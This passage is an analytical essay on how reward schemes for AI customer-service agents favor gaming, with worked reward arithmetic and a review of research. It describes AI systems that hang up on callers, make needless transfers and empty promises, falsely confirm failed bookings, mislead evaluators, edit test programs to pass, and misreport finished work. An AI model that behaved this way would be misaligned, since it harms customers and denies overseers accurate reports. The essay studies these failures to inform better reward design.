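The averages also combine easy and hard calls. Suppose half the callers have easy faults, which take 10 minutes and which the system solves 95 percent of the time. The other half have hard faults, which take 30 minutes and which it solves 25 percent of the time. The averages are still 20 minutes and 60 percent. But an honest attempt at a hard fault scores only 0.40 − 30w, so hanging up on those callers scores higher once w exceeds about 0.0035. A system that can tell the two kinds of fault apart in the first minute would start dropping hard cases when w is about a sixth of the threshold calculated from the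 averages.

Now suppose the center scores every transfer as zero. A transfer then earns −2w, so training would make transfers rare, and the empty promise becomes the best choice. Necessary transfers disappear too. If a caller needs a repair that only a specialist can do, a pointless 20-minute attempt earns 0.20 − 20w, because one caller in five gives up. Hanging up earns 0.30 − w. Both can beat the transfer that the caller needs.

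It would be better for the system's reward to include everything that happens to the caller after the transfer. If the specialist does no better than the system would have done, the transfer scores 0.68 − 22w, always slightly less than an honest attempt. If the specialist solves 95 percent of cases in the same 20 minutes, the transfer scores 0.96 − 22w, which is more than an honest attempt unless w is above 0.14. The reward then favors a transfer when it helps the caller enough to justify the extra two minutes.

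### How training moves toward the hang-up

Policy-gradient training is the usual name for the method that makes well-rewarded choices more likely. On this example it works as follows:

1. The system takes a batch of calls. It doesn't always do the same thing, but makes each choice with some probability.
2. After seven days, a program computes the reward for each call.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the batch, so that each call has a score above or below zero.
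4. It adjusts the system to make the choices in above-average calls more likely and those in below-average calls less likely, in proportion to the score.
5. The adjusted system takes the next batch.

With w = 0.03, and leaving out transfers and promises for now, a system that starts with 98 honest attempts and 2 hang-ups in every 100 calls earns an average reward of 0.084. An honest call earns 0.40 if the caller stays away and −0.60 if they return. A hang-up earns 0.97 if the caller stays away and −0.03 if they return. The strongest upward push therefore comes from a hang-up after which the caller gives up, and the strongest downward push comes from an honest attempt that fails.

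If p is the share of calls that end in a hang-up, the average push toward hanging up is

p × (1 − p) × (reward for hanging up − reward for an honest attempt)

When 2 percent of calls are hang-ups, the expected update toward hanging up is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.19, or about 0.004. When half are hang-ups, it is 0.048, about 13 times as large. The hang-up rate therefore rises slowly at first and then quickly. With a step size of 1, the system takes about 150 updates to go from hanging up on 2 percent of callers to hanging up on half. Starting from 0.2 percent, it would take about 1,350.

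If p is zero, the push is zero too. Hanging up would still earn 0.27 if the system tried it, but training uses only calls that took place, and the system never hung up in any of them. Training is also unlikely to reinforce a very rare practice, because a batch of 100 calls will usually contain no example of something the system does once in 100,000 calls.

That protection is limited because a language model doesn't choose from a fixed list of actions. A system that never hangs up may sometimes skip a line test or say goodbye a minute early. At w = 0.03, saving a minute raises the reward unless it makes at least three more callers in a hundred call back. Training can gradually shorten the calls until something close to a hang-up is no longer rare.

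### The practices one by one

The table applies to an agent whose episodes are each one conversation and whose reward includes the named term but no penalty aimed at the practice. The practices in the last four rows seem to depend on human motives.

| Practice | Reward term that favors it | Can a chat or voice system do it? | Would training find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging up | Cost per minute, if a caller who gives up counts as a success | Yes, if it can end the conversation | Yes, and on hard cases first |
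| Blaming a bad line | The same | Yes on voice; in chat it can claim an error | Only if something punishes plain hang-ups, since the pretense takes longer |
| Needless transfer, including of angry callers | Repeat calls or ratings charged to the next person | Yes, if it can hand over | Yes, even if time costs nothing |
| Telling the caller to ring another line | Cost per minute | Yes, by saying so | Yes, if calls to the other line don't count as returns |
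| Refusing a colleague's transfer | Retention or rating | Rarely, if the software answers first | Unlikely, for lack of the chance |
| One-line notes | Cost per minute or per word | Yes, if it writes the notes | Yes, because the next call is another episode |
| Ticking "resolved" or closing early | A result read from the system's own record | Yes, if it sets the status | Yes, quickly, since it sets a status on every call |
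| Recording a false reason for the call | Call types left out of the score | Yes, if it picks the code | Yes, where the code excuses that same call |
| Empty promises, or discouraging another call | No return within the window | Yes, by saying so | Yes, even if time costs nothing |
| Stopping the clock with a needless question | A deadline that pauses for the customer | Yes | Yes, since questions are common anyway |
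| Begging for a top score | The customer's rating | Yes | Perhaps, if it moves the rating |
| Trading a credit for a score | Rating, with no charge for the money | Only if it can issue credits | Yes, if it can |
| Keeping unhappy callers from the survey | Average of the returned ratings | Only if it sends surveys or edits contact details | Yes for skipping the invitation; false details may be too rare |
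| More offers after a clear request to cancel | Retention | Yes | Yes |
| Confirming a cancellation but not entering it | Retention | Yes | Yes, since a mistake is enough to start it |
| Needless holds | Retention | Yes, by silence or slow replies | Only if waiting costs nothing |
| Inventing sales, pledges or call results | A result read from the system's own record | Yes, if it enters results | Yes |
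| Dummy calls | None | Only if it can place calls | No, unless they count as handled calls |
| Stretched after-call work | None | Yes, by delaying the next call | No |
| Sabotage and retaliation | None | Yes | No, unless the reward ranks it against others |
| Mutual cover | A shared reward at most | Only if it checks others' work | Not out of loyalty |

A voice system could do all five things that Ofcom found agents doing at Virgin Media. A reward for retaining customers would favor each of them, although a penalty for call time would discourage the long holds and repeated offers.

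An agent can game a target most easily when it writes the record used to calculate its reward. AI systems have falsified records when their instructions only set a quota. In one scenario from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a system that had to fill a medical study changed ineligible patients' laboratory results. AI systems seem equally prone to giving customers too much credit. In *EAIR* (2026), systems under pressure to meet service targets exceeded a $40 compensation limit in 48 of 60 simulated runs.

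Training would teach a system only some of the miscoding that a dishonest human agent might use. Hiding a repeat call under a false code raises the reward for the earlier conversation, so training reinforces what the system did there instead of the false coding. Only a reward pooled over many conversations would link the false code to its benefit. But recording a failed call under an excluded type, such as an outage, improves the reward for that same call, so training can reinforce it directly.

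The system could learn to skip surveys without any reward for skipping them. Suppose the engineers train only on conversations that have a rating. Inviting an angry caller to take the survey usually earns a low reward, so the system becomes less likely to invite such callers and therefore more likely to skip the survey, even though conversations without a survey are never used in training.

A learning agent may also find shortcuts that managers of human agents have not had to list. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026), a model trained on telecom support could make progress either by using its own tools or by guiding a simulated customer through the steps. It drifted toward whichever was easier, which weakened its learning of the tools. A real caller would notice that the system left the work to them.

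### Practices without a number behind them

The Telstra agent avoided answering customers by ringing his own phone for 45 hours. A learning agent trained one conversation at a time gains nothing from the time between conversations, so neither a dummy call nor a long pause over the notes would raise its reward.

A different reward could lead the system to make dummy calls. If the engineers added up the reward over a whole shift and the system could place calls, a one-minute call to an unused number would earn 1 − w, because nobody would call back about it. The call log would look much like the Telstra agent's, but the system would be inflating its count of successes rather than avoiding work.

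Retaliation is harder to reproduce in a learning agent. The retailer's agents cut their own commission by retaliating, and a system that did the same would get a lower reward, so training would make the behavior rarer. Sabotage depends on the pay or reward scheme. A system rewarded for outscoring another would, like an agent in the Chicago contest, gain from the other's failures, and it needs no ill will to do so.

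Agents cover for each other out of loyalty, or because they expect a colleague to return the favor. Neither motive applies to a system that starts afresh after each conversation. But a company might use one AI system to grade the calls of another. If it trained both on the grades, lenient grading would be rewarded more than strict grading, and the grader would be in a similar position to the Virgin Media managers who had little reason to uphold reports against their own teams.

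### Can a cost per minute stand in for tiredness?

A learning agent can find some of these practices. Engineers have long known that a system that loses a little reward at every step may end the episode early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for learning methods, reduces the problem to three states. The system can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or go to the third and finish. Finishing at once is best if the reward for each step is −1, and never finishing is best if it is +1.

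Whether the penalty does harm depends on how an episode can end. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) trained systems on simple navigation tasks. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end the episode. When there were other ways to end it, they produced shorter episodes but fewer successes. A call can also end without the problem being solved, for example through a hang-up, a transfer or a promise.

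A common remedy is to penalize ending early, as *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes for simulated bodies that fall over. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 for hanging up would raise the value of w at which hanging up becomes worthwhile from 0.02 to about 0.046. The penalty would not deter the system from transferring callers or persuading them to hang up first.

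Engineers who want shorter answers from language models use a similar penalty for each token (a word or part of one). A common formula, given in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), penalizes length only when the answer is correct and gives a reward of 0 otherwise. Applied to the calls, it would penalize minutes only when the caller doesn't call again. An honest attempt would score 0.68 − 13.6w and a hang-up 0.30 − 0.3w, so hanging up would score higher once w exceeded about 0.029 instead of 0.02. The formula works much better for mathematics problems, because a system that gives up on one gets no reward, whereas in the call center some of the callers it gives up on count as successes.

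Even with a sound test of success, a large penalty on length can do damage. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) explains that too large a penalty pushes the reward for a long correct answer toward zero. In the example this happens at w = 0.05, when a solved 20-minute call earns no more than an instant failure. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues that under a constant penalty, the length that maximizes reward is shorter than the length that maximizes accuracy. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that suggests shopping searches, reports that steady pressure for brevity without a check on quality eventually removed the model's reasoning.

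But pressure for brevity doesn't have to lower quality. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) cut the length of a model's output by more than 70 percent while keeping it at least as accurate, and attributes earlier losses in accuracy to poor training technique. It measured success by whether the answer was correct, whereas call-center agents can meet some targets when an impatient caller gives up.

Corner-cutting can also appear when engineers don't penalize the system for taking time. Stoianov and colleagues found that some early versions of their system nearly stopped consulting the bank's documents. A small reward for looking things up reduced the share of answers with unsupported or rule-breaking statements from 32.5 to 26.7 percent, but doubling the reward raised that share to 30.7 percent.

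Human agents tire over a shift, so hang-ups caused by fatigue should be more common late in the day. A learning agent's penalty per minute is the same on the first call as on the thousandth, so its hang-ups should depend on the length and difficulty of the call. A manager could look for this difference in the call records.

A learning agent could also come to stretch after-call work, without being tired, if its reward were added up over a whole shift. At w = 0.04 an honest call earns −0.12 on average, while waiting earns 0. If the engineers had also blocked the hang-up, the transfer and the promise, the system would do best by putting off the next call for as long as possible. The table's verdict on this practice holds only if each conversation is its own episode.

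Behavior that looks like fatigue has already appeared in a model. Cognition, which builds a coding assistant, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished as it seemed to approach the limit on how much text it could process at once, even when plenty of room remained. Cognition calls this "context anxiety," but a mistaken estimate of the remaining room would be enough to produce it. The behavior could come from training in which unfinished work earned no reward, or from imitating how people write when short of time.

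### Pleading for a job it doesn't have

A salesperson who tells a customer "I'll lose my job if you give me a low score" may be telling the truth. A learning agent has no job to lose, but it can learn to say this without having a reason to. If the reward is the customer's rating, and customers who read the sentence give higher ratings, training will make the agent use it more often.

The agent would have to produce such a plea before training could reinforce it. Similar pleas appear in plenty of human writing, but a system that introduces itself as software is unlikely to make them often. The gain may also be small. If a plea raised the average reward by 0.03 and a needless transfer raised it by 0.32, establishing the plea would take about ten times as many updates as establishing the transfer from the same starting point. Customers might also find the claim absurd and mark the system down,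 as one car buyer did to a salesman he didn't believe.

A reward like the one Stoianov and colleagues use would discourage the false version, because it gives less credit for statements that the system's records don't support. It probably wouldn't discourage "a five would really help us," which hardly makes a factual claim. Training on ratings would therefore probably produce something milder than the car dealers' pleas and harder to object to. If the customers are simulated, the result depends on whether the simulation's builders made them open to pity.

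### Habits copied from people

Engineers usually build a customer-service agent from a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, and may then train it to imitate transcripts of human agents. Through imitation, the system can pick up a practice without having the motive behind it. For example, if an exhausted human agent claims the line is bad to end a call, a system trained on the transcript can learn to make the same claim, however busy the day is.

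A learning agent can copy only the practices that appear in its transcripts. These include excuses, pleas, curt replies to rude callers and pointless transfers. They don't include human agents resting during after-call work, and they rarely include colleagues covering for each other, which mostly happens off the phone.

Copying can turn an honest sentence into a misleading one. Stoianov and colleagues had software check 8,680 factual claims from the bank's human operators against the records that the learning agent could see. About a quarter lacked full support, though the true share was probably lower, because about a third of the software's flags in a test of 100 examples were false alarms. Some 480 of the flagged claims concerned procedures, such as when support would respond or whether the bank could reconsider a decision. An operator who promises a reply by a certain date may have looked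 it up, but a system that learns to write the same sentence has no basis for the date, even if it has no intention of putting the customer off. The bank's engineers responded by rewarding the system for covering only the claims that it could verify.

Once a model has learned a practice by imitation, reward can spread it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic puzzle set in computer code. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a small test program checked the result. It could also earn the same reward without solving the puzzle, by editing the test program or changing the target.

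When the researchers trained eight models on the reward alone, only two learned to cheat. They then had models that had not learned to cheat imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, and about 1.2 percent of these passed by cheating. The models still hardly ever cheated after the imitation. When training on the reward resumed, some began to cheat within 100 updates, and one eventually cheated on 96 percent of problems. That model's cheating stayed near zero when the researchers removed the cheating examples before the imitation.

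The examples also influenced which cheat a model learned. The model that cheated on 96 percent of problems had seen examples and rewrote the test program, while a model that found cheating through the reward alone changed the target. One 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, did not cheat even after it was trained to imitate the examples. These results concern code and single answers, so the share of bad transcripts that would matter in a conversation is unknown.

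Still, the usual way of choosing transcripts has the weakness that Khalifa and colleagues found. Suppose a center trains its system on old calls and keeps only those after which the customer didn't ring back, the same measure that its agents had learned to game. If 5 percent of the old calls were hang-ups, about the rate at the Israeli bank, the figures from the worked example imply that hang-ups make up 2.3 percent of the calls it keeps. If 5 percent contained empty promises, their share rises to 5.8 percent, because customers ring back less often after empty promises than after honest calls.

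A learning agent may copy more than phrases. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that such patterns arise because training pushes models to act like a character with human traits. The Decoder reported that the model cheated more on its tasks when the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and less when they strengthened the one for "calm."

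This weakens the division between practices that need human motives and practices that don't. A model might learn something that works like desperation from human writing, and cheat more when a task goes badly. The result comes from one model, studied by the company that made it, and doesn't show that the model feels anything. It also concerns cheating that earns reward. A copied habit that reduces reward, such as retaliating against rude callers, would tend to fade during training, though one that had little effect on reward could persist.

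### Whether helpful habits hold

The same reasoning works in favor of honest service. A typical language model has had a lot of training in being helpful before anyone trains it on call-center figures, and it rarely hangs up on anyone. In the puzzle experiment, six of the eight models got better at the real task even though the cheat was always available. Habit led them toward the real task, much as conscience seems to lead many human agents toward honest service.

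In the training arithmetic, a helpful habit gives p a low starting value. A system that starts by hanging up on 0.2 percent of calls takes about nine times as long to reach half as one that starts at 2 percent, but its rate still rises. Helpfulness from earlier training therefore delays the rise, and training may end before hang-ups become common. If training goes on long enough, the reward can wear the habit down. Khalifa and colleagues saw some models abandon correct solutions they had been able to produce and use the cheat instead.

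Engineers can make the habit more durable by charging the system for moving away from its starting behavior. With a charge of strength β, the odds of a practice settle at

starting odds × e^(gain in reward ÷ β)

where e is about 2.72. Take w = 0.03, β = 0.1 and a practice that starts at 2 percent of calls. If hanging up is the only alternative to an honest attempt, it gains 0.19 and levels off at 12 percent. If transferring is the only alternative, it gains 0.86 and takes over 99 percent of calls. A charge strong enough to hold back the transfer would also hold back most of what the engineers hoped to teach.

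Some human agents are also more restrained than others. When the fundraising company seemed to stop checking pledges, perhaps one agent in five at the affected center changed their behavior, and the honest majority limited the damage. If a company replaces those agents with one learning agent, every caller deals with the same habits. Callers get more consistent treatment than a mixed workforce would give them if the agent stays honest, but if the reward erodes its honesty, there are no honest agents left to limit the damage.

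## What have AI systems trained on such rewards done?

In the last section's arithmetic, training moved a learning agent toward whatever its reward favored, even when this left customers worse off. Since 2024, researchers have tested parts of this prediction, mostly with rewards that resemble a satisfaction score. A thumbs-up is easier to collect or simulate than a record of whether a caller phones back within a week.

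### A booking that never went through

The experiment closest to a call center comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). One language model played customers who wanted to book something, such as a flight, and rated the replies of another, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama could call a booking tool, but the tool returned an error that the customers couldn't see. The customers tended to give Llama negative feedback if it mentioned the error.

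The model had been through safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well. Within a few rounds of training on the ratings, it was telling customers that failed bookings had succeeded. At other times it asked whether they really wanted to travel in such weather, or requested more details as if it had never tried to book.

The false confirmation resembles what some Virgin Media agents did when they agreed to a cancellation and never entered it. In both cases the customer can't see the company's records and finds out later. But the Virgin Media agents were protecting a commission that a cancellation would have reduced, while the learning agent gained nothing from the missing booking. Its reward came only from the customer's reaction during a two-exchange conversation, and the customer could not come back later to complain about the flight.

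Williams and colleagues then tried to stop the lying by using another model to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. The system stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered customers away from booking, which is harder to notice. The worked example in the last section had the same weakness, because blocking transfers made the empty promise the best choice.

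In another part of the experiment, users told a chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and only 2 percent rewarded it for encouraging them. After training, the chatbot encouraged those users and gave the others proper advice, telling the two groups apart by clues about their character. Call-center agents who mention the survey only at the end of pleasant calls are also sorting customers, though to avoid bad ratings rather than to give harmful advice.

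A quality audit would often miss this. If 2 percent of conversations involve such a user, a random sample of ten has less than a one-in-five chance of including one. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed little change in the trained models.

The researchers sometimes had the model write out its reasoning before it replied, and the model nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Some human agents may also justify their behavior to themselves. The survey at the fundraising company couldn't rule out that agents who cheated thought badly of their employer to excuse their cheating.

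The main limit is that all the feedback came from simulated customers. The result depends on customers who punish honesty about a failed booking, and some real customers would presumably prefer to be told. The researchers argue that the feedback is realistic for at least a minority of users. They found the same effects in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In conversations of up to ten exchanges, however, training was too unstable to show whether the behavior gets worse.

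### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people to find out whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on human approval, makes answers better or only more convincing.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer. In another, it wrote a short program. The researchers used automatic rewards during training instead of having people rate every answer. For the questions, they tried two versions of a reward model, which is software trained to predict human judgments. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed two simple tests, because a trial had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

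They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, with 250 problems for each task. The evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten per program and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
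| Questions, reward model trained on the same kind of task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three setups. Although nobody had designed the reward to encourage it, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed simple tests.

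A caller who gives a 5 for a confident explanation that later proves wrong is in a similar position to these evaluators. The programs resemble the Virgin Media agents who could pass the audit of a hold by murmuring every three minutes, since both met a check without serving its purpose. The evaluators judged only whether an answer was correct and had the text in front of them, whereas customers also rate politeness and the outcome, and often can't check what an agent tells them. Customers may therefore be easier to mislead, but the experiment didn't test this.

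### Hearts and thumbs from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a general chatbot partly on its users' reactions. Users can put a heart on a reply, but do so for only about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

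They then gave three versions of the chatbot to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with the most weight on hearts got 28 percent more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and a version with a third of that weight got 9.7 percent more. Hearts are so rare that the 28 percent increase is only about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

The replies became more cheerful. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so a goodbye may predict a heart. The reward model also gave lower scores to proper refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

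The goodbyes resemble a mild form of survey begging, close to the behavior that the last section described as a likely result of training on ratings. A human agent who turns warm just before the survey is also trying to raise the score without having improved the service. But the chatbot never asked for a heart or mentioned what one was worth, and nobody could feel sorry for it. The effect of refusals may matter more in a call center, because a system trained on ratings alone would tend to learn that turning down a refund is a mistake, even when the rules require it.

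On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users too much. OpenAI said that May that it had added a similar reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said such feedback can favor agreeable replies, and that several changes together had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. A trial with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

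A manager who saw satisfaction scores rise while agents told callers what they wanted to hear would have the same trouble. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this case how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The model was also a general chatbot, not a support system. The problem was much easier to see than gaming in a call center. It was public within days, while the Israeli bank's managers took at least ten months to notice the hang-ups.

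### Vouchers for unhappy customers

A learning agent that can give away money could use it to raise its ratings. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, came close to testing this at Meituan, a Chinese company. Their simulated customers complained about late, damaged or missing food deliveries, and the system could offer a voucher. For each turn of the conversation, the reward was

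customer's final satisfaction + judge's score for the turn − λ (only if the turn offered a voucher)

where the judge is another model that checks the reply against service rules. The charge λ rises when the system gives vouchers in more than 30 percent of conversations and falls when it gives fewer. The table shows results for the smaller of two models with the more difficult set of customers.

| How the researchers prepared the model | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
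|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 77.5% | 2.13 |
| Imitation of selected service conversations | 41.7% | 2.00 |
| Reward without a charge for vouchers | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Reward with a fixed charge | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Reward with an adjustable charge | 30.8% | 2.74 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that without the penalty, the system raised satisfaction by giving out too much compensation. The figures only partly support this. The system did exceed the limit, which its reward left out, but it gave vouchers about half as often as the model with no extra training, and its customers were no happier than those of the system with the adjustable penalty. Most of the gain in satisfaction must therefore have come from something other than vouchers.

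These results don't show the system giving vouchers in exchange for high scores, and a voucher is often the right response to spoiled food. Every simulated customer gave a score, so the system also couldn't learn to tell which customers would fill in a survey.

Imitating human agents reduced the share of conversations in which the smaller model offered a voucher, but raised the larger model's share from 37.9 to 45 percent. Both models still exceeded the 30 percent limit. Gao and colleagues warn that copying human agents also copies their costly habits, such as conceding too early. Large general-purpose models with no training for the job offered vouchers in 70 to 93 percent of the same conversations.

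### Customers who are programs

Much of this research depends on simulated customers, and a learning agent can exploit their habits. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares systems trained with two versions of the same simulated customer, one that gave very predictable replies and one that varied them more. The system trained with the predictable customer earned more reward, and earned it sooner, but then did worse on τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service test τ-bench. The system trained with the varied customer held its performance.

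A human agent who knows which phrases please a particular supervisor has learned something similar. But complaints from real customers can correct the human agent's habit, whereas the learning agent had interacted only with the program.

Simulated customers also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found this difference by replacing the simulated customers with people on 165 τ-bench tasks, while keeping the service system and scoring the same. This is a reason for caution about the booking and voucher experiments, which used only simulated customers.

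One response is to train the simulated customers, as *MIMESIS* (2026) does while keeping the support system fixed. The simulated customer earns reward for being difficult in believable ways, such as stating something false or holding back information. The researchers halve the reward when the customer describes the behavior it is supposed to show instead of showing it. The Postal Service banned closing notes such as "Will talk to carrier" to stop a similar shortcut.

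In *RL-ADA* (2026), a customer earns reward when the service system misroutes its request. The service system gains 1 point for picking the right tool and loses 1 or 1.5 for a wrong one. It also loses 1.2 for skipping the identity check and 1.8 for not using a tool that the request needed. At the end, a judge adds a score between −2 and 2. The service system's reward penalizes misrouting directly, whereas one based on repeat calls can favor a needless transfer. It works only to the extent that the engineers already know which tool is right. They chose the weights from early observations and left testing others for later.

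### Evasive answers and handovers

The bank's referral system, described in the last section, is the clearest example of a system that avoids work because it can do so without losing reward. Stoianov and colleagues tried a reward that counted only whether the bank's records supported the system's statements, which a system can satisfy by stating very little. They compared this reward with others in a test on 500 past conversations.

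| What the reward counted | Answers with unsupported or rule-breaking statements | Replies that addressed the customer's need | Conversations answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported statements only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Matching the human operator's supported facts only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Both, equally balanced | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Final version, with penalties for specific faults | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

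The system was rewarded only for supported statements, so it gave short replies, left parts of the question unanswered or deferred to a human operator. A call-center agent who transfers a hard call to keep handle time down does much the same, but the system was avoiding the risk of a false statement and had no reason to save time. When rewarded only for matching the operator, it did the opposite, repeating useful facts and making up others.

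The final reward gives nothing for a handover unless the customer seems to be asking for a person or there is nothing for the system to look up. These exceptions are meant to preserve necessary transfers, which would also be lost if every transfer scored zero, as described in the last section. The trained system answered 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.3 percent for the untrained model, but the share of replies that addressed the customer's need fell from 89.0 to 71.5 percent. This measure counts ignored requests for a human as failures, so some of the drop may come from customers who should have reached an operator.

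The bank then tested the system on live customers for eight days, sending about 17,500 conversations to it and a similar number to the older scripted program. The share closed without an operator rose from 63.3 to 80.8 percent, and the share of customers who contacted the bank again within 48 hours fell from 34.1 to 28.9 percent. Reviewers found at least one error in 9.3 percent of the new system's conversations, against 25.9 percent of the older program's, which suggests that the service really improved. The fall in repeat contacts would be weak evidence of this by itself.

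The bank used these live figures to choose a system and did not train on them. In an earlier trial, it compared three trained versions and picked the one that closed the most conversations without an operator. One of the others had scored better at imitating the form of good operator replies but closed fewer conversations. Picking the best of three versions on a live figure favors systems that score well on it, but far less strongly than thousands of training steps would.

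### Saying that a task is done

Systems that work on computer tasks sometimes report work they haven't done. *Tmax* (2026) describes a system trained with rewards to carry out tasks by typing commands. In one test, it had to extract figures from a set of invoices. It accidentally deleted the originals, created empty files with the same names and typed in the figures it thought were right. In another test, it took a secret key straight from the program it was supposed to attack, wrote that this was "cheating," and submitted the result anyway.

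This resembles what Postal Service staff did when they closed complaints without solving them, and it is even closer to an agent inventing a record. But the invoice case began with an accident, and no deadline or bonus was at stake. Both attempts scored 0, so the cheating didn't help on that test. The researchers found only these two clear cases in a light check, and didn't show whether training on reward caused them.

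In June 2026, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that its estimate of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the model's cheating. This suggests that current models exploit scoring rules.

Giving a system a way to report a defective task seems to reduce cheating. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested eight existing models on coding problems. A short instruction not to cheat reduced cheating in most of them, but six still cheated sometimes. A formal written policy brought the overall cheating rate down to 9.7 percent. When the researchers combined the policy with a way to report defective tasks, cheating disappeared in six models and remained mainly in two of Google's.

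First-tier agents at Virgin Media also had an honest option, which was to transfer a customer who wanted to leave, but the company's limits penalized them for using it. The coding models were not penalized for reporting a problem. The result might not hold for a system trained with a penalty on every report, like Virgin Media's penalty on transfers. The experiment also gave the models new instructions rather than retraining them.

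### What happened at Alibaba

The best evidence on AI systems with real customers comes from a field experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened when an AI system answered customers, across 647 agents and 680,676 chats in August 2024. The paper does not describe any training on these outcomes, so the results can't show what a system would learn from them.

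Alibaba let the system take some standard requests, which made up about 6 percent of chats. Randomly chosen agents supervised it on these requests and took over if it got stuck, while the other agents answered everything themselves. On the standard requests, chats became 16.8 percent shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 points out of 5. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. This increase could be chance in the daily analysis, but it was statistically significant in a second, hourly analysis.

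The chats at Alibaba were shorter because replies came faster and fewer people were involved, and there was no sign that the system was cutting customers off. A manager who looked only at chat length would have been pleased, as with the Israeli bank's hang-ups, but at Alibaba the manager could have seen a problem in the ratings at once.

Wang and colleagues matched the 11,069 system-started chats with similar chats handled entirely by human agents. The effects depended on how each chat ended.

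| How the chat went | Chats | Chat length | Customers who returned (points) | Rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system finished alone | 3,874 | −64.6% | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the system's ability | 4,879 | +19.1% | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| The agent took over without a flag | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 (borderline) | −0.52 |

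The paper's percentages for chat length are approximations based on logarithms. The exact fall for chats that the system finished alone is about 48 percent.

Customers disliked the system even when it handled their request without a human agent and they were no more likely to contact the company again. The researchers attributed this to how the system communicated. Training it on ratings would push it to sound more like a person, while training it on repeat contacts would do little to change its style.

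Agents did worst with frustrated customers, replying more slowly, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions than in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues think the agents gave up because the chat already looked lost. Alibaba also paid for these standard chats by volume, apparently without the quality bonus that applied to other chats, so an agent earned nothing extra by winning an angry customer back. But pay was the same for all takeovers, so it can't explain why agents worked harder on some than on others.

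The comparison for frustrated customers is also the least fair. The software picked out chats that were going badly, and some of those customers would have been unhappy whoever handled the chat. The researchers could match these chats with human ones on things such as the type of request, but not on how angry the customer was about to become.

The agents who supervised the system got slightly higher ratings (by 0.09 points) on the requests it didn't handle. They also finished those requests 1.8 percent faster and switched away from the chats less often. The system may therefore have improved service for customers it never spoke to, and a reward computed separately for each conversation would not count that benefit.

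### Practices that the experiments leave out

None of the studies above trains a support system on live handle times, resolution rates or satisfaction scores. Han and colleagues come closest on satisfaction because they trained on hearts from real users, but their system was a general chatbot. Stoianov and colleagues come closest on resolution, but they used live figures only to choose between versions.

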